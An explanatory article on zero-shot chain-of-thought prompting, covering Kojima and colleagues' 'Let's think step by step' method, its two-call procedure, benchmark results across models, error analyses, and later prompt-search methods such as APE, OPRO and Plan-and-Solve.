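# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting: "Let's think step by step"

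## How the two prompts work

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, or Zero-shot-CoT, is a method for getting a large language model to write out its reasoning before it answers a question. The user supplies the question and starts the model's answer with a fixed sentence, "Let's think step by step." The model continues from there, usually with something like a worked solution. A second prompt then asks for only the final answer. Kojima, Gu and colleagues introduced the method in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. Before then, researchers had mostly got this kind of reasoning out of a model by giving it examples of solved problems first. On text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model used for the paper's main experiments, the method raised accuracy on one set of school arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent.

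A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt is the text this process starts with. If it ends with a sum and the words "The answer is", the likely continuation is a number. A prompt is called few-shot if it includes several solved examples before the real question, and zero-shot if it includes none.

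Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added intermediate reasoning steps, which they called a chain of thought, to the examples in few-shot prompts. An ordinary few-shot example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, then states that the answer is 11. Their version first works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. They wrote eight such examples by hand and put them before each new question. Very large models then solved the questions in the same style and got many more right than when the examples gave only the answers. The paper reports no results for the same models without examples, so it doesn't show whether the examples taught the models how to reason or only indicated what sort of answer to write.

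A year earlier, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had argued for something close to the second reading in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They held that few-shot examples mostly direct GPT-3 to a task it has already learned, and that a well-chosen phrase can do the same. One of their phrases was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." When they used it to ask for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x·x, GPT-3 wrote out steps and correctly stated that f(3) = 9, but concluded that the answer was 27 instead of 81. They credited hobbyists who had been sharing similar tricks on blogs and Twitter since 2020. They gave a few demonstrations but did not measure the phrase across tasks. The idea of a reasoning phrase therefore already existed when such a phrase was first measured this way in 2022.

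### The procedure

Write x for the question. Kojima and colleagues put it into a template with a slot for a trigger phrase, so that the first prompt, x′, reads "Q: [question] A: Let's think step by step." The sentence sits after the "A:", as the opening words of the answer. The model then generates the reasoning z by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable next token every time:

$$z_i = \arg\max_w P(w \mid x', z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$$

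"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" reports no error bars because it uses greedy decoding, which makes the output repeatable. Generation ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. For models without instruction training, generation also stops at the string "Q:", because such a model may finish one answer and then make up the next question.

The reasoning usually contains the answer somewhere, but a program cannot count on finding it in any particular place. Hence the second prompt, answer extraction. It joins the first prompt, the reasoning and an answer trigger a, and the model continues once more:

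$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_w P(w \mid x', z, a, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{j-1})$$

The answer trigger is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for arithmetic and "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" for multiple choice, and there is also a version for yes-or-no questions. Only the first prompt is the same across tasks, since the answer trigger includes a hint about the format. The hint seems to matter little for arithmetic, where a plain "Therefore, the answer is" did about as well on most of the problem sets. Reynolds and McDonell had earlier used a similar phrase, "Thus, the correct answer is", to make GPT-3 give an answer. They decided when to insert it by tracking the probability GPT-3 assigned to the phrase after each token.

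The second call returns text, so a parser, an ordinary piece of code, extracts the answer. For numerical questions, it deletes commas and keeps the first number, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. For multiple-choice questions, it keeps the first capital option letter, and for yes-or-no questions, it keeps the first "yes" or "no".

Direct answering, the baseline, needs only one call. The prompt is the question followed by "The answer (arabic numerals) is", and the same parser reads the result. In probabilistic terms, direct answering draws on P(y | x), the distribution over answers given the question. With a chain of thought the model produces reasoning and answer jointly, which Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, write as

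$$P(y, z \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

The right-hand side matches the two calls. The first generates the reasoning from the question, and the second generates the answer from both. Strictly, x should also include the trigger phrase, and in the second factor the answer trigger too. Greedy decoding follows only one of the possible z, so an error in an early step stays in the text and all later text builds on it. Self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer, is one way to reduce the effect of such errors.

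In one example, Kaleb buys 14 boxes of chocolate candy and gives 5 to his little brother. Each box holds 6 pieces, and the task is to find how many pieces he has left. In the first call, text-davinci-002 calculated that 14 boxes held 84 pieces and 5 boxes held 30, leaving Kaleb with 54. The second prompt consisted of the question, the trigger phrase, that reasoning and the arithmetic answer trigger. The model output "54", and the parser kept it. When the prompt contained Wei's eight worked examples instead, the same model calculated 84 but then subtracted 5 pieces rather than 5 boxes, giving 79. This example is hand-picked, and the worked examples did better overall.

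### Why writing the steps can help

Reynolds and McDonell gave the usual explanation before the method had a name. If the model's first token has to be the answer, the model must compute it in a single pass through its network. Some problems are too hard for one pass but easy in pieces, and the model can use text as scratch paper. To answer Kaleb's question at once, the model would have to do two multiplications and a subtraction in one pass. When it writes out the steps, 84 and 30 become part of its input, and only the subtraction is left for the answer.

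The trigger phrase contains no arithmetic and no method. On this account, it only makes a worked solution the likely continuation, presumably because phrases like it come before worked solutions more often than before bare numbers in the model's training text.

All of this is plausible, but Kojima and colleagues did not test it directly. They compared accuracy with the sentence, without it, and with other sentences in its place. They did not alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, or look inside the model. Studies of similar set-ups provide better evidence.

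To test whether extra length explained the improvement, Wei and colleagues used examples that led the model to write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed about the same as with bare answers. Putting the reasoning after the answer also brought no real gain. So, at least with few-shot prompts, the improvement depends on writing steps with content before the answer, rather than on extra length alone or the presence of relevant knowledge somewhere in the output.

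Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested when models compute their answers. They gave open-weight models small synthetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict values from the model's internal activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the problem statement recovered the value of A only 17.9 percent of the time. Once the chain was under way, a probe could recover it nearly always. They also transplanted activations from a run on a different problem. Doing this in the written chain could switch the final answer to that of the other problem, while doing it in the problem statement had little effect. So these models worked out the answer while writing the chain, rather than justifying one they had already reached.

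Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on long multiplication, then changed one carry digit in its written working from 2 to 4 partway through a solution. The model went on to write 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of the correct 59451, as one would expect if it was computing from the altered digit. But when the multiplier was 1, the model tended to copy the other number and ignore the changed carry. Evidently, a model can ignore a written step if the sub-problem is easy enough to skip.

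Together, these studies make the scratch-paper account fairly convincing for multi-step arithmetic, but none of them tested the trigger phrase alone on text-davinci-002. Wei's and Kudo's prompts contained worked examples, and Zhu's model had special training. The account also looks weaker for questions that need recall more than calculation. Kudo and colleagues cite other researchers' work in which a probe could predict the answer before the chain began, on tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

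### Where the pipeline breaks

Some of the method's errors come more from a limit on output length than from faulty reasoning. Kojima and colleagues capped each generation at 128 tokens, or under a hundred words of English (256 tokens for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model). In one problem, Wendy sells all but 3 of the 9 chocolate bars in a box at $3 each, so she makes $18. The model began an algebraic solution, introduced a variable x, restated the price, and ran out of tokens mid-sentence. The program still added the answer trigger to the unfinished text, and the model answered $12.

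When the reasoning is truncated, answer extraction can sometimes do the last step of the calculation. In another run, which used Reynolds and McDonell's phrase as the trigger, the model had to work out how long 16 pieces of candy would last at 8 a day. The limit cut it off just before the division, but the second call still produced "2 days". Answer extraction can also give a wrong answer after the reasoning has reached the right one. PaLM correctly worked out that a flock of chickens needed 20 more cups of feed, then added an unrelated line about the distributive property, and gave 12 in the second call.

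It is hard to say how often solutions were truncated, but truncation probably accounts for well under a fifth of the errors on MultiArith, the arithmetic set with the large gain. Kojima's team examined 50 wrong answers from that set and classified 20 percent as "others", a category that includes truncated solutions, misread questions and cases where the model never began to reason.

The parser can also be too generous. One question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, asks what is necessary for getting in shape. The model concluded that exercise, diet and sleep all were, and in the second call answered "B, C, and D". The parser kept only the first letter, B, which stood for exercise and was correct. On a question about satisfying curiosity, the model answered "A, B, C, D, or E" and was marked correct because the right option was A. The same rule would mark a hedge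 wrong if the correct letter came second. Kojima's team checked 50 CommonsenseQA answers that had been scored as correct and judged the reasoning wrong in 22 percent of them, mostly because of hedges like these. Direct answers go through the same parser, but a model that has just discussed every option at length has more opportunity to name several.

### Two calls or eight examples

Few-shot chain-of-thought needs no second call because every example ends with a sentence like "The answer is 11." The model copies the form, and the program looks for those words. However, someone has to write the examples in the right format.

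Wei and colleagues considered the work of writing examples minimal, and for their purposes it was. They used one set of eight examples for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. The fifth was multiple choice and needed its own set of four, and the commonsense and symbolic tasks needed other sets. Kojima and colleagues found that commonsense examples helped far less on arithmetic problems than arithmetic examples did, so reusing examples across unlike tasks is unreliable.

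Zero-shot-CoT makes two model calls per question and few-shot prompting makes one, but the difference in computation is smaller than those counts suggest. A few-shot prompt makes the model read eight worked solutions along with every question. The extraction call in Zero-shot-CoT rereads the question and the reasoning, but it normally generates only a few tokens. Zero-shot-CoT mainly saves people the work of writing examples. That work might take a researcher with a single benchmark an afternoon, but nobody could write the right examples in advance for a service whose users can ask about anything.

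## What the sentence gained in the original experiments

Kojima and colleagues tested their one fixed sentence on 12 datasets. Six contain arithmetic word problems, two test commonsense knowledge, two involve simple operations on symbols, and two test other logical reasoning, one through working out dates and the other through tracking objects as people swap them. The main results come from two of the arithmetic sets. MultiArith has 600 short problems that take more than one operation, such as finding how many pieces of candy are in 2 boxes of chocolates and 5 boxes of caramels if every box holds 4. GSM8K has 1,319 wordier test problems. In one of them, James buys a plane for $150,000, rents a hangar for $5,000 a month and spends twice as much as that on fuel, and the model must find his total cost for the first year.

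GSM8K was a hard test in 2022 but no longer is. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes it as saturated, meaning that researchers attribute the remaining mistakes of good models to faulty labels, and reports errors in about 5 percent of the problems. Faulty labels at that rate limit how high a model can score, but they can't produce a 30-point difference between two prompts.

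The team tested 17 models, from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with text-davinci-002 as the default. They ran each experiment once, using greedy decoding, which makes the zero-shot scores repeatable. The scores still depend on which problems are in the set. The 95 percent margin of error is about 3 points either way for the score of 78.7 percent on 600 problems, and nearly 6 for AQUA-RAT, a multiple-choice algebra set with only 254 problems.

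The table shows text-davinci-002's accuracy in percent. "Tailored" prompts for the answer include a format hint, such as "(Yes or No)", and "plain" ones don't.

| Dataset | Problems | Direct, tailored | Zero-shot-CoT, tailored | Direct, plain | Zero-shot-CoT, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 508 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| AddSub | 395 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| MultiArith | 600 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
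| GSM8K | 1,319 | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| AQUA-RAT | 254 | 22.4 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 31.9 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| Date Understanding | 369 | 49.3 | 67.5 | 33.6 | 61.8 |
| Shuffled Objects | 750 | 31.3 | 52.4 | 29.7 | 52.9 |
| Last Letters | 500 | 0.2 | 57.6 | – | – |
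| Coin Flip | 500 | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |

### Gains and losses by task

Apart from MultiArith and GSM8K, the most striking result is on Last Letters, where the model has to join the last letters of four names, so that "Vinny Landon Miguel Caitlyn" becomes "ynln". The model got 1 of 500 items right when it answered directly and 288 when the sentence was added. With the sentence, it wrote down each letter before joining them, but sometimes joined them incorrectly. For one set of names it correctly listed t, k, e and a, then answered "tkaea".

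Direct answers were about as accurate as random guesses on AQUA-RAT, which has five options per question, and Shuffled Objects, which has three. Adding the sentence raised accuracy above chance on both, though on AQUA-RAT this meant only 28 more correct answers.

The sentence made little difference on SingleEq (17 more correct answers) and AddSub (10 fewer), which contain easier problems that don't need several steps. Extra steps can also lead to wrong answers on such simple problems. In one AddSub problem, the model had to work out how much Melanie spent on three video games, given their prices and the fact that she already owned 4 others. It correctly added the prices to get $22.58, but then subtracted the 4 games and answered $18.58.

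Kojima and colleagues are generous in counting SVAMP, another set of short word problems, among their substantial gains. The sentence added 33 correct answers in 1,000, which chance could produce. With the plain wording it added 50, which is a bit more convincing, but PaLM 540B gained nothing on the same set.

Adding the sentence lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house". The right answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly. Kojima and colleagues point out that many of these chains of reasoning are sensible even when the answer is wrong, and suggest that the method improves commonsense reasoning in a way that the score doesn't measure. But in this case the sensible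 chain led the model away from a correct answer. They also sorted 50 wrong CommonsenseQA answers by hand, and attributed 62 percent to commonsense mistakes and 28 percent to logical mistakes.

### How much of the gain is answer format

Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time, but direct answering with the tailored prompt scored 12.7 percent on StrategyQA and 12.8 percent on Coin Flip. StrategyQA questions require several facts (would JPEG be a good format for an image of Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man*?). In Coin Flip, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after four people each do or don't turn it over. Scores this far below chance suggest a problem with the format of the answers. The model probably often continued "The answer (Yes or No) is" with text that contained neither word, leaving the parser no answer to mark as correct, but the paper prints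 no examples of these outputs.

With the plain wording, direct answering scored 54.3 percent on StrategyQA and 53.8 percent on Coin Flip. The apparent 42-point gain on StrategyQA becomes a 2-point loss. Kojima and colleagues published both sets of figures and did not claim an improvement on commonsense questions. The gain on Coin Flip falls from 79 points to 34, which is still large, since direct answering did no better than guessing.

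The arithmetic gains remain large because plain direct answering got only 22.7 percent on MultiArith and 12.5 percent on GSM8K. Even comparing the better of the two direct scores with the worse of the two Zero-shot-CoT scores for each dataset leaves gains of 56 points on MultiArith, 28 on GSM8K, 21 on Shuffled Objects and 12.5 on Date Understanding. CommonsenseQA looks worse on this comparison, with a loss of 8.6 points.

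### The sentence against examples

Direct answering is a weak baseline, because in 2022 people normally gave such a model examples. Eight plain examples, each a question with its bare answer, brought text-davinci-002 to 33.8 percent on MultiArith and 15.6 percent on GSM8K. Two examples did just as well. With the sentence and no examples, the model scored much higher on both benchmarks.

Worked examples raised accuracy more than the sentence did. The eight written by Wei and colleagues gave 93.0 percent on MultiArith and 48.7 percent on GSM8K. The gap was smaller on GSM8K, the harder set, where two worked examples (41.3 percent) were barely better than the sentence (40.7 percent). Putting "Let's think step by step" at the start of each worked solution gave 92.8 percent on MultiArith and 51.5 percent on GSM8K, so the sentence adds little once the prompt contains worked solutions.

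When the team put worked examples from CommonsenseQA in front of MultiArith problems, however, accuracy was 27.0 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for the sentence. In one sample problem, Paige and her friends recycle 16 pounds of paper and earn a point for every 4 pounds. The correct answer is 4, but the model answered 3 in one line, with no working. The reasoning in the CommonsenseQA examples is about which option fits best, and it did not prompt the model to calculate.

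The same CommonsenseQA examples did much better on AQUA-RAT, scoring 31.9 percent against 22.4 for direct answering. AQUA-RAT is also multiple choice, and Kojima and colleagues conclude that models use examples to infer the answer format more than the task. They also report that the mismatched examples did worse than the sentence on both datasets. The difference on AQUA-RAT is only four problems, so only the MultiArith result is strong evidence.

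The paper also gives two different scores for matching worked examples on MultiArith, 88.2 percent in this comparison and 93.0 percent in the main one, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Few-shot results can change with the choice and order of examples, and two different sets of four worked examples gave 89.2 and 90.5 percent. A gap of a few points between few-shot scores in this paper is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

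### Size and training

The sentence made little difference to small models. On MultiArith, the original GPT-3 models with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters scored between 1.3 and 2.0 percent with direct answering and between 1.7 and 2.3 percent with the sentence. Five models from other families, with up to 13 billion parameters, all stayed below 4 percent. Of these, GPT-2 repeated "Todd's brother, Todd, eats 32 cupcakes" until it ran out of tokens. GPT-J produced the layout of a worked solution without the content, writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on past 20 with nothing after any of them.

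At 175 billion parameters the sentence began to work, and OpenAI's later training made a big difference to how well. These are the MultiArith scores for the original model, davinci, and the two instruction-following models that came after it:

| Model | Direct answering | Eight plain examples | Zero-shot-CoT | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
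| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 33.8 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by fine-tuning davinci, according to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The fine-tuning more than doubled accuracy with "Let's think step by step", while accuracy with worked examples fell. If it had simply made the model better at arithmetic, both scores should have risen. More likely, it made the model readier to follow the sentence as an instruction.

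The change from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 is harder to interpret. Kojima and colleagues understood the two to differ in their fine-tuning data. According to Ye and colleagues, they also had different starting points, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of source code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) cite a 2022 suggestion by Fu and Khot that the code was partly responsible for the improvement between the two series, including in chain-of-thought reasoning. Fu and Khot were speculating from finished models, since nobody outside OpenAI could train the same model without the code and compare.

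PaLM is useful as a check because another company built it. On GSM8K, the sentence raised accuracy from 2.1 to 2.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version, from 7.0 to 10.5 percent for the 62-billion version and from 12.5 to 43.0 percent for the 540-billion version. The largest model also improved from 25.5 to 66.1 percent on MultiArith and from 23.4 to 36.1 percent on AQUA-RAT, but stayed at 63.1 percent on SVAMP.

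Self-consistency, with a vote over 40 sampled chains, raised PaLM's score with the sentence to 70.1 percent on GSM8K and 80.5 on SVAMP. With worked examples, PaLM scored 56.9 percent on GSM8K with a single chain and 74.4 with 40, so voting cut the lead of worked examples over the sentence from 14 points to 4. Much of the sentence's disadvantage on a single try seems to have come from unreliability. Voting requires 40 times as many chains, and the paper has no score for a vote over 40 direct answers.

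On GSM8K, adding the sentence corrected PaLM's answers to 35.3 percent of the problems, but it also made PaLM fail 4.8 percent that it had solved without it. PaLM got another 7.7 percent right both with and without the sentence, and 52.1 percent wrong both ways. Some of the new errors occurred because the sentence occasionally made PaLM output endless blank lines, not because PaLM reasoned incorrectly.

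### What went wrong in the chains

An answer can be right by luck, so Kojima and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect MultiArith solutions from text-davinci-002. The reasoning was sound in 94 percent of the correct ones, so luck explains little of the high score on this dataset. The figure was 98 percent for solutions the model produced after seeing worked examples.

The team noted that Zero-shot-CoT tends to continue past the right answer. In one problem, a restaurant charges $5 for an adult meal and lets children eat free, and a group of 15 includes 8 children. With the sentence, the model correctly found that the 7 adults' meals cost $35. It then wrote "Now we just need to add the two numbers together", added the 8 children to the 35 dollars, and answered $43. With worked examples, it stopped at $35. A plausible explanation is that worked examples, unlike the sentence, show where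 a solution ends. The counts are small, though, with an unnecessary step accounting for 5 of the 50 errors with the sentence and 1 of the 42 with worked examples.

However, plain miscalculation was less common with the sentence (4 errors out of 50) than with worked examples (11 out of 42). After worked examples, the model often put several operations into one expression. For 5 roses and 5 daisies at $6 each, it wrote 5 * 6 + 5 * 6 = 60 + 30 = 90. With the sentence, it calculated $30 for the roses, $30 for the daisies and then $60 in total.

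### Latent ability and unknown training data

Kojima and colleagues took their results as a hint that large models have "broad cognitive capabilities" that a simple prompt can bring out. They also admitted that they did not know what the models had been trained on. Whatever a model does after the sentence must come from its training, so without knowing the training data, it is unclear whether the model learned to reason in general or had seen a great many solutions to these kinds of problems.

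"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" argues against memorisation mainly on the grounds that the gains appeared in several large models and outside arithmetic as well. The Last Letters and Coin Flip results are better evidence, because the team generated those questions from randomly chosen names and the models can hardly have seen them before. MultiArith had been public since 2015, so the models may have seen its questions in training.

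They also appealed to OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, whose appendices describe the fine-tuning data and show no special effort on multi-step reasoning. This argument weakened when *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002 by the method in that paper. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data but a different procedure, which a commenter on the post identified as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations by people and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. If many of those outputs were step-by-step solutions, OpenAI had in effect trained the model to produce the kind of answer the sentence is meant to elicit. Ye and colleagues could not determine from OpenAI's documentation which tasks the fine-tuning covered.

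Fine-tuning can't fully explain the gain, because the original davinci had none and still went from 3.3 to 19.0 percent. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) describes an experiment with PaLM-2 Large, another model without instruction training. The researchers gave it no instruction to reason, but made it begin its answer with the second most probable token, or the third, and so on, instead of the most probable one. Some of these answers contained step-by-step reasoning that greedy decoding would have missed. This suggests that pretraining alone can make a model capable of such reasoning.

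Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of the ability in the training data. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their pretraining. They estimated how much each document had affected the models' output on 40 factual questions and on 40 mathematical ones with an instruction to think step by step. The estimate approximates how the output would have changed if the document had been left out of training.

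The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions tended to show a procedure, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line, and a document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others. This is good evidence that the models were not looking up the mathematical answers. It is weaker evidence of a general ability to reason, because the documents helped across problems of the same type, and Ruis and colleagues chose only types on which the models already scored at least 80 percent.

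## Other trigger phrases and Plan-and-Solve prompting

Kojima and colleagues tested 16 phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002 to find out how much the wording matters. They called a phrase instructive if it encouraged reasoning, misleading if it discouraged reasoning or misdirected it, and irrelevant if it had nothing to do with reasoning.

| Phrase | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | instructive | 78.7 |
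| First, | instructive | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | instructive | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | instructive | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | instructive | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | instructive | 70.3 |
| Let's think | instructive | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | instructive | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | instructive | 45.7 |
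| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |
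| No phrase (direct answering) | – | 17.7 |

Even the weakest instructive phrase more than doubled the score for direct answering, while none of the other seven phrases beat direct answering by more than seven problems, so extra words alone don't help. "First," is enough to prompt a worked solution, without mentioning thought. Kojima's team took it from a robotics project, where it started a list of actions for a robot. "Let's think" mentions thought but not steps, and scored 21 points less than "Let's think step by step". The low score for "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer" is ambiguous, because a model that obeyed it would reason and still score badly.

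The order at the top is much less certain. "Let's think step by step" beat "First," by eight problems out of 600, which could easily be chance. Its lead of 39 problems over Reynolds and McDonell's phrase about splitting the problem into steps is more likely to be real. The team also compared the phrases on the same problems that gave the headline result. If they picked their sentence because it came top here, 78.7 percent overstates its accuracy, though probably not by much, since five other phrases scored above 70.

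### Searching for better phrases

Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) proposed Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). A model generates instructions for a task, a program scores each one on sample data, and APE selects the one with the highest score.

To find a reasoning phrase, "Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers" first collected chains of thought that text-davinci-002 had written after "Let's think step by step" and discarded those that ended in a wrong answer. A model then completed a sentence starting with "Let's", placed between each question and its chain. The paper selected the sentence that made the remaining chains most probable, which was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..."

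This search scored phrases by how likely they made Kojima's successful chains, rather than by measuring accuracy directly, so it is unsurprising that the winning phrase resembles a longer version of Kojima's sentence. The new phrase raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 3.3 points on MultiArith, to 82.0 percent, and by 2.3 points on GSM8K, to 43.0 percent. These gains amount to 20 and 30 more correct answers, respectively, and either could be due to chance. The phrase improved on the original in only 6 of the 12 datasets. The appendix describes the chains as coming from the original paper, which suggests that the search had already used some of the problems in the final test.

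Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gave the searching model more information. In their method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), an optimizer model reads the 20 best phrases so far, with their scores, from worst to best. The prompt also includes three sample problems with answers and asks for a new phrase that would score higher. The optimizer writes eight new phrases each round. A scorer model then uses each one on about 260 GSM8K training problems, and the results go into the next prompt. By default, this repeats for 200 rounds, and then the researchers run the phrases on the test problems.

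One search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5 percent on the training problems. By the sixth round it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2 percent. After another 101 rounds it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2 percent, solving about five more of the training problems.

These are the GSM8K test scores, in percent, for two Google models. PaLM 2-L had no instruction training here, and text-bison did.

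| Phrase | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| APE's phrase | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Break this down. | 79.9 | – |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 | – |
| Let's work through this problem step-by-step: | – | 68.5 |

The prompt APE found with text-davinci-002 did not keep its advantage on PaLM 2-L. It scored 13 points lower than "Let's think step by step" and slightly lower than "Let's solve the problem", which doesn't ask for steps. On text-bison, it solved 16 more problems than "Let's think step by step", which is practically a tie.

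The mention of a deep breath probably has little to do with the phrase's result, since "Break this down" came within four problems of it. Yang and colleagues listed the phrase with the best test score for each pair of models, which slightly inflates the winning scores, but not by enough to explain a lead of 111 problems over "Let's think step by step".

Small changes in wording could have large, unpredictable effects on PaLM 2-L's score. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5 percent, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines it with Kojima's "Let's think step by step", scored only 49.4 percent, well below either prompt alone.

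Yang and colleagues also ran OPRO on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, most of them not arithmetic. With PaLM 2-L, the phrases OPRO found beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 of the tasks. However, comparing them with one fixed sentence is a bit unfair, because OPRO found a different phrase for each task, and some were closer to task instructions than to trigger phrases. For a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, one phrase explained how to make such a joke and gave three examples.

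The search also needs a capable model. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, reran it on GSM8K with the same model as optimizer and scorer:

| Model | Let's think step by step | OPRO's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 24.3 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 39.4 | 28.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3 | 76.9 |

OPRO's phrase for LLaMA-2 70B was "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection with school arithmetic. The search on the 7B model found the same phrase, which beat Kojima's sentence there by more than 5 points. So the smallest LLaMA model is an exception to the paper's conclusion that small models search poorly. The loss on the 13B model is only about 20 problems, and the results for Mistral and the 70B model are stronger evidence for that conclusion. The LLaMA-2 13B search also depended heavily on the wording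 of the request for new phrases. Four versions led to scores between 10.4 and 31.2 percent. On Gemini-Pro, where the method worked, the search took 21 hours and generated about 170,000 tokens to gain 5.6 points.

### Plan-and-Solve

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, started instead from the mistakes Zero-shot-CoT makes. They ran it on 100 GSM8K problems with text-davinci-003, the successor to Kojima's main model, and got 46 wrong answers. They attributed 7 to calculation errors, 12 to missing steps and 27 to misunderstanding the problem.

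The first Plan-and-Solve prompt, PS, is meant to reduce missing reasoning steps. It keeps Kojima's two model calls but replaces the trigger phrase with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem," followed by a sentence instructing the model to carry out the plan and solve the problem step by step. A longer version, PS+, adds instructions to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals" and to calculate intermediate variables while paying attention to correct calculation and common sense.

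In one PS+ example, 20 percent of the 20 students in a dance class take contemporary dance, 25 percent of the rest take jazz, and everyone else takes hip-hop. The model had to find what percentage of the whole class takes hip-hop. It listed the given numbers, wrote a five-step plan, and followed it to reach 60 percent.

The model didn't always follow its plan so closely. In another problem, a cafeteria orders 49 apples and only 9 students want fruit. The model planned to subtract the number of apples from the number of students, which would give −40, but then calculated 49 − 9 = 40 and got the right answer.

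These are the accuracies on the six arithmetic datasets, in percent, all with text-davinci-003. The worked examples numbered eight, or four for AQUA-RAT.

| Dataset | Zero-shot-CoT | PS | PS+ | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 58.4 |
| AddSub | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| AQUA-RAT | 38.9 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| SingleEq | 88.1 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
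| SVAMP | 69.9 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Average | 70.4 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

On average, PS+ scored within a point of prompts with worked examples, without needing any. On GSM8K, planning seems to have contributed more than the other instructions. A prompt that asked the model to extract the variables and then solve step by step, without making a plan, scored 50.5 percent, which is worse than Kojima's "Let's think step by step." Adding an instruction to calculate intermediate variables raised the score to 54.8 percent, still below Kojima's prompt.

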